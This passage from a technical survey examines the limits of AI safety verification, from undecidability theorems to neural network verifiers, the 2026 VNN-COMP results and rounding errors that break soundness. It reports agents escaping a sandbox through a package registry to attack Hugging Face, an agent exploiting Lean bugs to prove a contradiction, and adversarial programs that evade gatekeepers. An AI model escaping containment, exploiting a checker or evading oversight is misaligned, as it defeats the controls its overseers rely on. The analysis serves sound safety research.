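Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) go much further in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, arguing from Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. This may be true of some of its behaviour, but it does not follow that every property of the system is undecidable. A computer that can run any program but has no connection to a mail server will never send mail, even though many questions about its calculations are undecidable.

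A more capable AI system does not remove Turing's limit either. Kang and Kim consider a search for violations in which an AI proposes inputs and an ordinary program tests them. If the search always stops after a limited number of attempts, it will report "no violation found" for infinitely many unsafe programs, even if the AI has learned from every recorded attack. An AI that makes better proposals still finds more violations in the same time. It also finds more proofs, which Omohundro is counting on.

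### The finite-rulebook theorem

In another preprint from November 2026, Pérez-Acle examines what a gatekeeper can achieve if it needs evidence for every verdict. An AI assistant submits programs, and the gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones. A rulebook is checkable if each program it covers has a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a fixed program can verify in finite time. The theorem states that, for each of three requirements, no pair of checkable rulebooks sorts every program correctly.

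| Requirement | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can certificates cover every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: the program never performs a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality: its published output is the same whichever of two secrets it receives | No | No |
| Response: it eventually answers every request | No | No |

Confidentiality is harder than safety because even a leak can be impossible to confirm. If a program runs twice with different secrets and one output is shorter so far, the program may be leaking the secret or may only be running more slowly the second time. Violations of response, the requirement that every request eventually gets an answer, can also be impossible to confirm, because a request that has waited for a year may still get one.

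Pérez-Acle also proves that the requirements certificates can fully cover are those for which a finite record of the program's visible actions is enough to show compliance, whatever it does later. He therefore advises people who write rules to require a visible act where they can, such as publishing a signed statement before acting.

He also shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook leaves out. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden act if it finds one. It can refer to its own code because of a standard result in computability theory. A sound rulebook cannot contain that certificate, so the program searches forever and is safe. If the code that verifies the rulebook's certificates is n bits long, the program is only about n bits long.

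Such programs are rare among random ones. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs in the longest group, but tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. He concludes that the obstacle comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. That is only partly reassuring for AI safety, since a capable agent that wanted to get past a gatekeeper could write an adversarial program.

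### The Kolmogorov-complexity limit

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have a low complexity and a million random digits have a high one. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, a preprint from April 2026, uses this measure to argue that every verifier has a limit. He writes an AI system's input, its output and the policy it must follow as one text x, and P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. His verifier is a formal theory T that proves only true statements and whose proofs a program can list. The theorem is that, for every large enough n, T cannot prove any statement of the form

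P(x) and K(x) > n.

The proof is correct and closely follows a result Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. If T could prove K(x) > n for some x, a program could search T's proofs for one of a statement of this form, and then print x. That program would need only a fixed amount of code plus about log n bits to store n. For large n it would be shorter than n bits, which contradicts K(x) > n.

If a program can check a policy case by case, a fixed verifier can certify every compliant case, however complex. For example, if the policy is that no payment may exceed 500 euros, a verifier can compare the amount with 500 even when the input also contains a million random digits. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a certain complexity, but this does not follow from the theorem, which concerns proofs that x is both complex and compliant. T may be able to prove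 that x is compliant without proving anything about its complexity.

Hasan sensibly recommends that AI systems attach a proof to each output, but this would not help if his conclusion were right. He defines certification as the existence of a proof in T, so a case that T could not certify would have no such proof to attach.

His work builds on *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), which has the same gap. Vassilev argues that any set of safeguards will miss some harmful prompts. But the statement his proof shows to be true and unprovable is that every program that prints the prompt is longer than n bits. A filter can block a harmful prompt without proving anything about the length of those programs.

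### Systems that modify themselves

A proof about today's system may not apply after the system has changed its own code. Gumbau Mezquita studies this case in the June 2026 preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He represents self-modification as an update rule that turns a program's code into the code of its next version. He assumes that the next version's behavior depends only on the current version's behavior, that a program that never gives any output counts as unsafe and stays unsafe after the update, and that the update makes at least one safe program unsafe. Under these assumptions, he correctly applies Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update leaves its safety status unchanged.

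He then concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will still be safe after the update. This does not follow. In his own example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the update removes its answers to all inputs except 0. No program is safe after this update, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is right every time. The theorem holds only because it is hard to tell whether a program was safe before the update, but the conclusion assumes this is already known.

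The argument works if we instead assume that doing nothing counts as safe, as it does for the mail rule, and that an update redirects every message to an outsider. A program that runs M and e-mails a listed customer if M stops is safe before the update whether or not M stops. After the update, it is unsafe exactly when M stops, so no algorithm can correctly decide for every safe program whether it remains safe after the update.

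Even the repaired version concerns all programs under a particular kind of update, and developers can restrict the updates they allow. An agent could, every day, rewrite the part that drafts replies, and the proof about the gate would still hold as long as the gate and the list stayed fixed. Gumbau Mezquita's broader claim is therefore too strong when it says that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can keep a safety certificate. He accepts that restricted updates can fall outside his theorem, but he considers the restriction a loss of generality.

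He also argues that a second AI system cannot solve the problem by supervising the first, because the supervisor would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. The argument assumes that every supervisor also modifies itself in a way that can make it unsafe, which a small, fixed proof checker does not do.

### Safety, trust and general intelligence

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, a preprint from September 2025, prove that no AI system can have the following three properties together:

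- It is safe, meaning that it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer.
- It is trusted, meaning that people assume it is safe.
- It is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

In the simplest version of the proof, a program G runs the AI system on G's own code and asks whether G always stops. If the system answers yes, G runs forever; otherwise, it stops. A safe system cannot answer yes, so G stops. Anyone who trusts the system can follow this reasoning and prove that G stops, but the system cannot give that answer. The full proof also covers systems that answer at random or never finish. One of its lemmas holds only if the system is safe, and this assumption is missing from its statement, but the theorem includes it, so the result stands.

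The theorem is less alarming than its title because "safe" here means never giving a false answer, not avoiding harm. The system fails to be an AGI only because it abstains on a question about a program written to defeat it. The human's proof also assumes that the system is safe. A system that could give conditional answers might give the same result, that G stops if the system's answers are never false. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a safe system could still solve a vast number of useful problems, and they do not claim that human reasoning is better overall.

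The theorem also has a version with a time limit. For any number of steps T, there is a program with a short proof that it does not stop within T steps, but a safe system that runs for much less than T steps must decline to answer. Another version covers systems that give probabilities, which must be within 0.25 of the true value.

### What restricted designs give up

Developers can avoid these theorems by not trying to judge every possible program. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose building AI systems from a finite set of operations that designers have already proved to be aligned. They also require that these systems always stop.

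A program that always stops can still be unsafe, since it can e-mail an outsider first. Requiring programs to stop also doesn't make their safety decidable if inputs can be arbitrarily long. For example, a program could take an input n, run another program M for n steps, and e-mail an outsider if M has stopped by then. Every run ends, but the program is safe on all inputs if and only if M never stops. Pérez-Acle says that Melo and colleagues avoid this problem by using inputs of fixed length.

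Building a system from operations that are each proven safe also requires a proof that they remain safe in combination. An agent that is allowed to read confidential files and to e-mail listed customers can leak a secret by reading a file and then e-mailing its contents to a customer.

Finite memory makes every safety question decidable in principle. A computer with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states. If it runs for 2ᵐ steps without new input and has not performed the forbidden act, it has repeated a state, so it will keep looping and never perform the act. But even one kilobyte of memory allows about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states, too many to step through. Gumbau Mezquita correctly objects that no algorithm can verify a property across all possible finite machines, but a developer needs guarantees only for the machines it uses.

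A limit on running time has a similar drawback. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about what programs do within T steps must itself run for roughly T steps on some of them. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. He tested this on eight checkers with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The one that simulated the whole run was always right, and the other seven were always wrong about the programs designed to defeat them. A checker can be faster if it is allowed to return no answer for some programs.

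Several systems already in use accept restrictions of this kind.

| Restriction | Example | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Run only programs that arrive with a proof | Proof-carrying code | Safe programs for which nobody supplies a proof |
| Run only programs that a built-in verifier can prove safe | eBPF, which checks small programs before they run inside the Linux kernel | Safe programs that the verifier cannot analyse |
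| Limit the number of steps | Fees for each computing step on the Ethereum blockchain | Longer computations |
| Block the forbidden act while the program runs | Runtime monitors, such as the mail gate | A verdict in advance, so a task may fail halfway |

How many compliant programs a checker must reject depends on the property. Pérez-Acle examined every possible program in a very simple model of computing. A rule that accepts only programs with no forbidden instruction accepted 71.9% of the safe programs with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. For confidentiality, a rule that accepts only programs that publish nothing accepted 35.3% of the compliant programs with three states and 10.9% of those with five. Better methods reject fewer compliant programs. On 483,641 short programs in a richer model, they gave the correct verdict on safety for 98.2%, but on confidentiality for only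 42.6% of those whose status he could establish.

However, a gatekeeper does not need to accept every safe program. Pérez-Acle shows that it can do its job if there is a checkable list that includes every program it must accept and none that it must refuse. Such a list may be easy to write for a mail agent with a fixed set of tasks, but nobody can say in advance which programs a general assistant will need.

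### Four conditions for a proof to protect a deployed system

Kang and Kim identify four conditions that must hold for a proof of safety to protect a real system. These conditions break down much of what the trusted base has to get right.

**The verifier is sound.** An unsound verifier may accept an invalid proof. In 2026, Lean, a widely used system for writing and checking mathematical proofs, had several errors that allowed this, which its developers fixed after AI systems helped find them. An OpenAI agent had used one of the errors to prove a contradiction in two ways, and any statement follows from a contradiction. Users can reduce this risk by checking proofs again with an independent verifier.

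**The axioms are consistent.** If someone could use the axioms to prove a false claim of safety, some run of the program would end in a violation, and the same axioms could confirm that run by calculation. They would then prove both that the program is safe and that it is not, so they would be inconsistent. Such axioms cannot prove their own consistency, but every proof that uses them shares the risk that they are inconsistent, and mathematicians have studied that risk for about a century.

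A safety proof is useful only if its formal definition of safety matches what people mean by it. If the specification for an agent's mail gate covers only the "To" field, the proof can be valid even though the agent sends blind copies to outsiders. People have to find such gaps by reading the specification.

A safety proof about a mathematical model applies to the deployed system only if the real system cannot do anything that the model leaves out. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The environment's tests treated its package registry, a server that supplies software, only as a way of fetching packages. The agents found that they could also make it send requests to other servers. Kang and Kim point out that a proof based on the same description would have been valid, but the agents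 would still have escaped. No proof inside the model can reveal such a mismatch, so engineers have to compare the model with the real system and repeat this whenever the system changes.

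## Proofs about trained networks

Turing's and Rice's theorems do not rule out proofs about a single pass through a neural network, because a network with fixed weights carries out the same finite list of calculations on every input and always stops. For the most common type of network, an algorithm can decide whether any input in a given region produces a forbidden output. The difficulty is how long the algorithm takes, and most research in this field is about making it faster.

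### Bounds on a single neuron

A neuron in such a network multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and applies the function relu(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a neuron computes relu(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The difference is smallest at 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and largest at 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Both values are positive, so relu leaves them unchanged and the output lies in [0.1, 0.5]. If the specification requires an output below 0.6, these two subtractions prove that the neuron meets it for all of the infinitely many inputs in these ranges.

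In bound propagation, a verifier does this for every neuron in a layer and uses the resulting intervals as the inputs to the next layer. For an image classifier, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels, and each interval contains every value within ε of the original. The classifier gives each class a score. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is higher than the highest possible score for any other class, changing each pixel by up to ε cannot make the classifier assign the image to another class. Researchers call this property local robustness, because it concerns only images close to one original.

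Interval bounds are sound, but they can be much too wide. Suppose two neurons both output x, and a third subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but if x lies in [0, 1], interval arithmetic gives [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1], because it treats the two copies of x as independent. All the neurons in a layer depend on the same inputs, so this problem occurs throughout a deep network, and the excess width in one layer's bounds makes the next layer's bounds wider.

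More precise methods keep track of how the neurons' values are related. One uses zonotopes, which *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) defines as sets in which each quantity is a constant plus multiples of shared noise terms. Here x becomes 0.5 + 0.5e, with e anywhere between −1 and 1, and x − x is exactly 0. Zonotopes represent weighted sums without error, but *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains that they can only over-approximate a relu neuron unless it is stable, meaning that its input is never negative or never positive in the region. For an input z between −1 and 1, a suitable band for the output is 0.5z + 0.25 ± 0.25, which allows values up to 0.5 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. Each unstable neuron adds an error of this kind, so these bounds also loosen with depth, though more slowly.

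### Branch-and-bound and its cost

When the bounds are too loose to prove a property, a verifier can divide the problem into smaller cases. Splitting the range of x into ten equal parts narrows the bounds on x − x from [−1, 1] to [−0.1, 0.1]. Splitting works well for a network with five inputs. With 3,072 inputs, the number in a small colour image, splitting each range into ten would produce 10³⁰⁷² cases.

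For larger networks, verifiers split on unstable neurons instead. Consider relu(x) + relu(−x) for x between −1 and 1. Each term lies in [0, 1], so interval arithmetic puts the sum in [0, 2]. If x is at least 0, the first term equals x and the second is 0, so the sum is at most 1. If x is negative, the first term is 0 and the second equals −x, so the sum is again at most 1. Splitting into these two cases therefore proves an upper bound of 1, while interval arithmetic without the split gives only 2.

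The whole procedure is called branch-and-bound:

1. Compute bounds on the output. If they prove the property, stop.
2. Search for an input that violates the property. If there is one, report it and stop.
3. Otherwise, split the inputs or an unstable neuron into two cases and repeat the procedure for each.

*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a verifier that adds linear constraints to its zonotopes to represent such cases more precisely. Once every unstable neuron is fixed to one case, the network is linear over the remaining inputs, and an exact answer is easy to compute. But 50 unstable neurons can produce 2⁵⁰ combinations of cases, about a quadrillion, so the method depends on settling most combinations early.

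Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a relu network has a violating input is NP-complete, because a network can encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause, such as "p or not q or r", is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a neuron that computes relu(q − p − r) outputs 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. Two more neurons per variable can compute relu(p) − 2 · relu(p − 0.5). For p from 0 to 1, this is zero only at the two ends, so requiring it to be zero rules out the values in between. A verifier that was always fast could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

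This result concerns the worst case. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* on a set of 100 networks that encode 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables. Four verifiers solved all of them.

### Results of the 2026 competition

The VNN-COMP competition has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each case consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. In July 2026, 13 tools competed, and the main track had 3,373 cases. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 cases (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

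The table gives its results on seven of the 24 sets of cases in the main track. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mainly weights.

| Set | Parameters | Property | Time limit per case | Proved | Counterexample found | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence does not change its class | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice to aircraft meets safety rules | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 186 |
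| ViT | 68,000–76,000 | Local robustness | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Local robustness | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | Local robustness | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | Local robustness | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 200 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | Local robustness | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The overall share depends on the mix of cases. Almost a third come from safeNLP, whose networks are tiny, and without those cases α,β-CROWN solved 91%. The mix also changes from year to year, so the share doesn't measure how fast the field is improving. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists only 16 sets in the 2025 main track.

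Size alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every case for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The permitted changes in those cases ranged from a single pixel to the whole image. It proved only 123 of 200 cases for the ViT networks, which are about 2,000 times smaller. The ViT networks are transformers, the type of network behind language models, and they contain more complicated functions than relu. The set of ViT cases also excluded any that a simple method could prove.

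Another tool, ACT, reported that the property held in all 200 ViT cases. That would be surprising, since ACT finished tenth overall and gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. The competition could not determine whether ACT was right, because it counts a claim that a property holds as correct unless another tool produces a counterexample. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, in a set whose designers had hidden counterexamples where the usual searches would miss them.

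Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 cases solved and no wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code, which gives some support to Omohundro's expectation that AI will make verification take less effort. But the rules do not require tools to output proofs that a small independent checker could confirm. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal. Until tools produce them, anyone who relies on a verdict must trust the whole verifier, including how it handles rounding errors.

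Some of the properties matter for real machines. The 45 ACAS Xu networks advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first verified these networks, some cases took days and others never finished, but three tools now solve all 186 within the time limit. Another set tests whether a small network keeps a drone stable, and α,β-CROWN solved all 80 cases. In that set, a second neural network serves as the world model, representing the drone's motion. The proof applies to a real drone only if this world model is accurate, and the verifier does not check that.

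### Certified training and its cost in accuracy

Bounds on an ordinary network are often too loose to prove anything useful, so developers can train a network to have tighter bounds. In certified training, the algorithm computes the worst error the bounds allow for each training image and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The resulting network is easier to verify but less accurate.

For a benchmark in the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a recent method of this kind and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Standard accuracy is the share of unchanged images that a network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which the verifier also proves that no permitted change alters the answer.

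| Images and permitted change per brightness value | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
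| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of them correctly. Networks with a guarantee against changes of 8/255, about 3% of the brightness scale, are more than 30 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, and the guarantee covers only about a third of the images.

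Some cases also ran out of computing time, so these runs don't show whether the wide network or the normal one is more robust to changes of 2/255. The wide network appears less robust, but if the property held in every case that timed out, its certified accuracy would be 74.61%, against 72.62% for the normal network.

### Randomized smoothing

Bound propagation has to compute bounds for every neuron, which takes too long for many large networks. Randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues analysed in 2019, only requires running the network many times. It turns a classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. To classify an input x, g makes many copies of x, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each value in each copy, runs f on the copies and returns the most common answer.

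Suppose f assigns a noisy copy of x to class A with probability at least pA, and to any other given class with probability at most pB. If pA is greater than pB, then g returns A for every input closer to x than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Distance here is straight-line distance, with each input value as one coordinate. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

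The formula is derived for the worst possible f. Moving x by a distance r shifts all its noisy copies by r. For any f, this shift cannot lower the probability of A below Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ) or raise that of another class above Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). These bounds are equal when r = R, so A remains the most likely answer at any smaller distance.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an attacker could change a single value by almost 0.64, or all 3,072 values in a small colour image by almost 3/255 each, without changing g's answer.

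The theorem is exact, but its certificate is probabilistic because testers have to estimate pA from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the answer A, testers can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.9931. With σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of 1.23. Even 100,000 unanimous copies would raise the radius only to about 1.9. At this confidence level, about ten certificates in a test of 10,000 images may rest on an unlucky sample.

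The guarantee covers only g, the smoothed version, so a company must deploy g instead of f and run the network many times for each answer. But the method works on networks too large for most verifiers. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for changes up to a distance of 0.5.

### Certificates for language models

Smoothing and bound propagation both assume that a network gives one answer per input. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for language models, which choose tokens at random. Their verifier, BEAVER, bounds probabilities instead. In tests on private data, insecure code and toxic language, with models of 4 to 70 billion parameters, it certified prompts as risky up to 7.6 times as often as a sampling method with the same budget.

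Certifying that a prompt is safe is harder. To prove that at least 99.9% of responses are acceptable, the verifier must resolve 99.9% of the probability. Suppose it examines every partial response with a probability above 1 in 10,000. At most 10,000 partial responses of any given length can be that probable, so responses of up to 16 tokens require no more than 160,000 runs of the model. But a long e-mail can be worded in so many ways that nearly all the probability may lie in responses that are each less likely than 1 in 10,000. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no verifier can resolve everything above a given limit with fewer runs than BEAVER, so searching in a better order would not help.

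Other methods give distributional guarantees instead of certainty, using sampling to certify how often a model fails. Moon and Varshney describe two from 2026. C³LLM computes confidence intervals for the risk that a model produces harmful output in a multi-turn conversation, and it reveals failures that single-question tests miss. Lumos is a programming language for describing distributions of prompts, which statistical certifiers sample. Its uses include testing models that interpret both images and text in driving scenes. Such methods can handle very large models because they need only the models' responses.

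### Proofs based on a network's mechanism

A proof can be much shorter if researchers understand how the network works. Jason Gross and colleagues showed this in 2024 with small transformers that find the largest number in a short list. There are about 16.8 million possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but this quickly becomes impractical as lists get longer.

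The researchers found that these networks give most of their attention to the largest number and then copy it to the output. They could therefore prove a minimum accuracy by bounding how much attention goes to smaller numbers and how reliably the network copies. They tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds, while proofs based on a more accurate account of the mechanism gave stronger ones. The main obstacle was unexplained noise in the weights. A compact proof has to assume that all these small errors combine in the worst possible way, and the same assumption makes interval bounds loosen with depth.

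Later in 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the idea to networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof took about a third of the time needed to check every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained.

For larger language models, researchers often train a simpler replacement network to imitate part of the model, then read the replacement's features, which are easier to interpret. A proof based on those features would require the replacement to match the original. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on five families of small language models by comparing the 20 most active features before and after a change of wording. In GPT-2, a language model from 2019, swapping one word for a synonym left an overlap equivalent to about eight or nine of the 20 features in the worst layer of one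 type of replacement network. Rephrasing the whole sentence left about two. Part of this instability may come from GPT-2 itself, since 21% of the single-word changes also altered its next-token prediction.

Ladner and Althoff also used a verifier to bound the largest difference between a layer of the model and its replacement over a whole region of similar inputs. Retraining one replacement using such bounds reduced the certified difference by about 90%. Even so, they could guarantee the place of only two or three of the top 20 features. They had to build the region separately for each layer because current verifiers cannot follow a set of sentences through the full model. Their result therefore supports claims about individual layers, and a proof about the whole of GPT-2 is not yet possible.

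### The size gap and the missing specifications

The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, slightly fewer than VGG-16. Kimi K2, a language model from 2025, has about 1 trillion, according to Moonshot AI's technical report. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the larger of the two ViT networks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models. A proof about a whole e-mail would also have to cover hundreds of passes through the network, each depending on the tokens chosen before it.

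More computing power would not supply a specification. For example, some of the competition's networks generate pictures of a road, and each picture should show a vehicle at the distance the user requested. No formula defines what a vehicle at 20 metres looks like in pixels, so the designers attached a second neural network that estimates the distance. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of these 21 cases, but its proofs concern the second network's estimate and remain valid even if that network mistakes a shadow for a vehicle.

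The safeNLP cases also use geometry in place of meaning. A language model turns each sentence and its rewordings into lists of 30 numbers, and the specification covers the smallest box that contains those lists. A rewording that nobody thought of may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. A counterexample may be a point that corresponds to no sentence. The proof covers only the small classifier, so the language model that produces the numbers remains part of the trusted base.

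The mail agent's address rule has a precise specification, so a faster verifier would make a proof about the model itself more feasible. Even a verifier that answered every mathematical question instantly could not prove that a model is honest, because there is still no agreed definition of honesty to give it. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification either. A classifier trained to recognise dishonest answers could be used in place of a definition of honesty, but a model trained to satisfy the classifier might learn to give dishonest answers that the classifier misses.

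## How hardware arithmetic weakens a proof

Most of the proofs in the previous section concern a network's exact function. Rounding can make the deployed network violate a property that the exact function has.

### Rounding and the order of additions

Most neural networks use floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits, so it can store every whole number up to 2⁵³, about 9 quadrillion, but only the even ones just above that. The computer therefore rounds 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³. In exact arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 both equal 1, but a computer working from left to right gets 0 for the first and 1 for the second.

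A neuron with 3,072 inputs adds 3,072 products, and because of rounding, its output depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order can change with the processor. A single core may add eight numbers from left to right, while four cores may add two numbers each and then combine the results. Software libraries also divide the same calculation in different ways, and they often have a separate program for each level of precision. Lower precision makes each rounding error larger. The format bfloat16, common for language models, keeps only 8 significant binary digits and rounds 257 to 256.

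Batch size, the number of requests a server processes together, has a similar effect. A graphics processor (GPU) splits its work into pieces and processes them in parallel. *CoRun* (2026) explains that a single request gives the GPU little to do in parallel, so standard programs divide the sums differently for small and large batches. One user's results can therefore be rounded differently depending on how many other people are using the server.

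### Soundness for the exact function and for the deployed network

A verifier that is sound for the exact function needs to account for only one output per input. To be sound for the deployed network, it must account for every output the machine could produce, under any order of additions it might use.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity, ICML 2025) proves that the first kind of soundness does not imply the second. Its propositions concern the sum of a list of known numbers, because every neuron contains such a sum. The verifier in the first three propositions uses interval arithmetic, rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

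The first proposition is that the interval always contains the exact sum, and that it also contains the machine's result if the verifier adds the numbers in the machine's order and at the same precision. The second is that a verifier that picks one order can miss a possible result if the machine may use any order. In the earlier example, a verifier that computes 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gets the interval [1, 1], because no step needs rounding, but a machine that uses the other order outputs 0.

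To cover every order, the verifier could look for the orders that give the smallest and largest results. The third proposition shows that a simple rule, such as adding the largest numbers first, does not always find the smallest result. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding these orders is NP-hard, but they have not proved it. The last two propositions extend the results to zonotopes. Verifiers that use zonotopes widen their bounds to allow for rounding, but not always by enough.

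### Ten verifier configurations and a small image classifier

Szász and colleagues then tested real verifiers on a network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The network has two convolutional layers, which scan the image for small patterns, and a layer of 100 neurons. For 97 of the first 100 test images, the complete verifiers proved that changing each pixel by up to a tenth of the brightness scale would not change the network's answer.

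The researchers made altered versions of this network that classify 98.11% of test images correctly in some computing environments and only 0.11% in others. The behavior of two versions depends on numerical precision, and that of the other three depends on the order of additions. The researchers tested those three in eight environments, each using one of two software libraries, either an ordinary processor or a GPU, and batches of either one or ten images. With the PyTorch library on a GPU, Order1, one of these three versions, classified 0.11% of images correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten.

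A verifier that is sound for the deployed network should certify none of the 100 images for any altered version. The table shows how many of the ten verifier configurations failed this test.

| Altered network | Where it gave wrong answers | Configurations that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | At one of two precisions | 10 of 10 |
| Order1 | 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
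| Order3 | None of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |

Every configuration therefore failed on at least two networks. Three of the ten ran β-CROWN, which is part of α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition. The version tested ignored rounding errors in its own arithmetic. The configurations also included DeepPoly and DeepZ, whose developers claim both are sound under floating-point arithmetic.

The Precision result is more serious because that network fails at one precision, yet most configurations still certified about 97 images. The Order3 network worked normally in all eight environments, so a verifier with information that the network would run only in those environments could correctly accept it. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should reject it anyway, because listing every order that a complex environment might use is very hard. They also conclude that a practical verifier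 will need information about where the network will run, which the verifiers in the study lacked.

### Remedies for small networks

One remedy, which follows from the first proposition, is to make the machine always add in one known order and have the verifier use that order with the same precision and rounding. Bound propagation is then sound for the deployed network. Developers must record every detail of the calculation and repeat the proof whenever the hardware or the library changes any of those details. They also lose some speed, because the machine can no longer use the fastest order for each batch.

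Fixed-point arithmetic makes the order of addition irrelevant. It stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, such as 1/256, and adding whole numbers is exact unless the total is too large for the format. Multiplication still needs rounding, but each error has a known limit. The format covers only a narrow range of values, and a smaller step gives more precision but narrows that range further. Developers also have to convert the network to this format, which can make it less accurate.

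Another approach keeps floating-point arithmetic and allows for the worst rounding error. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, does this for certificates based on a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast a network's scores can change as its input changes. Let m be the gap between the top score and another class's score. In exact arithmetic, no change of size ε or less can close the gap if m is greater than L · ε. Murray's condition is

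m − L · ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0,

where E₁ bounds the effect of rounding on the gap for the original input and E₂ does the same for any input within ε of it.

These bounds depend on n · u, where n is the number of products in a sum and u is the largest relative error from one rounding. For 3,072 inputs in 32-bit arithmetic, n · u is about 0.0002. In the 16-bit format float16 it is 1.5, so the possible error is larger than the numbers themselves, which makes the bound useless. Bfloat16 is even less precise, and Murray had to exclude it.

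The table shows the share of 10,000 test images that each method certified for three networks. Fashion MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing.

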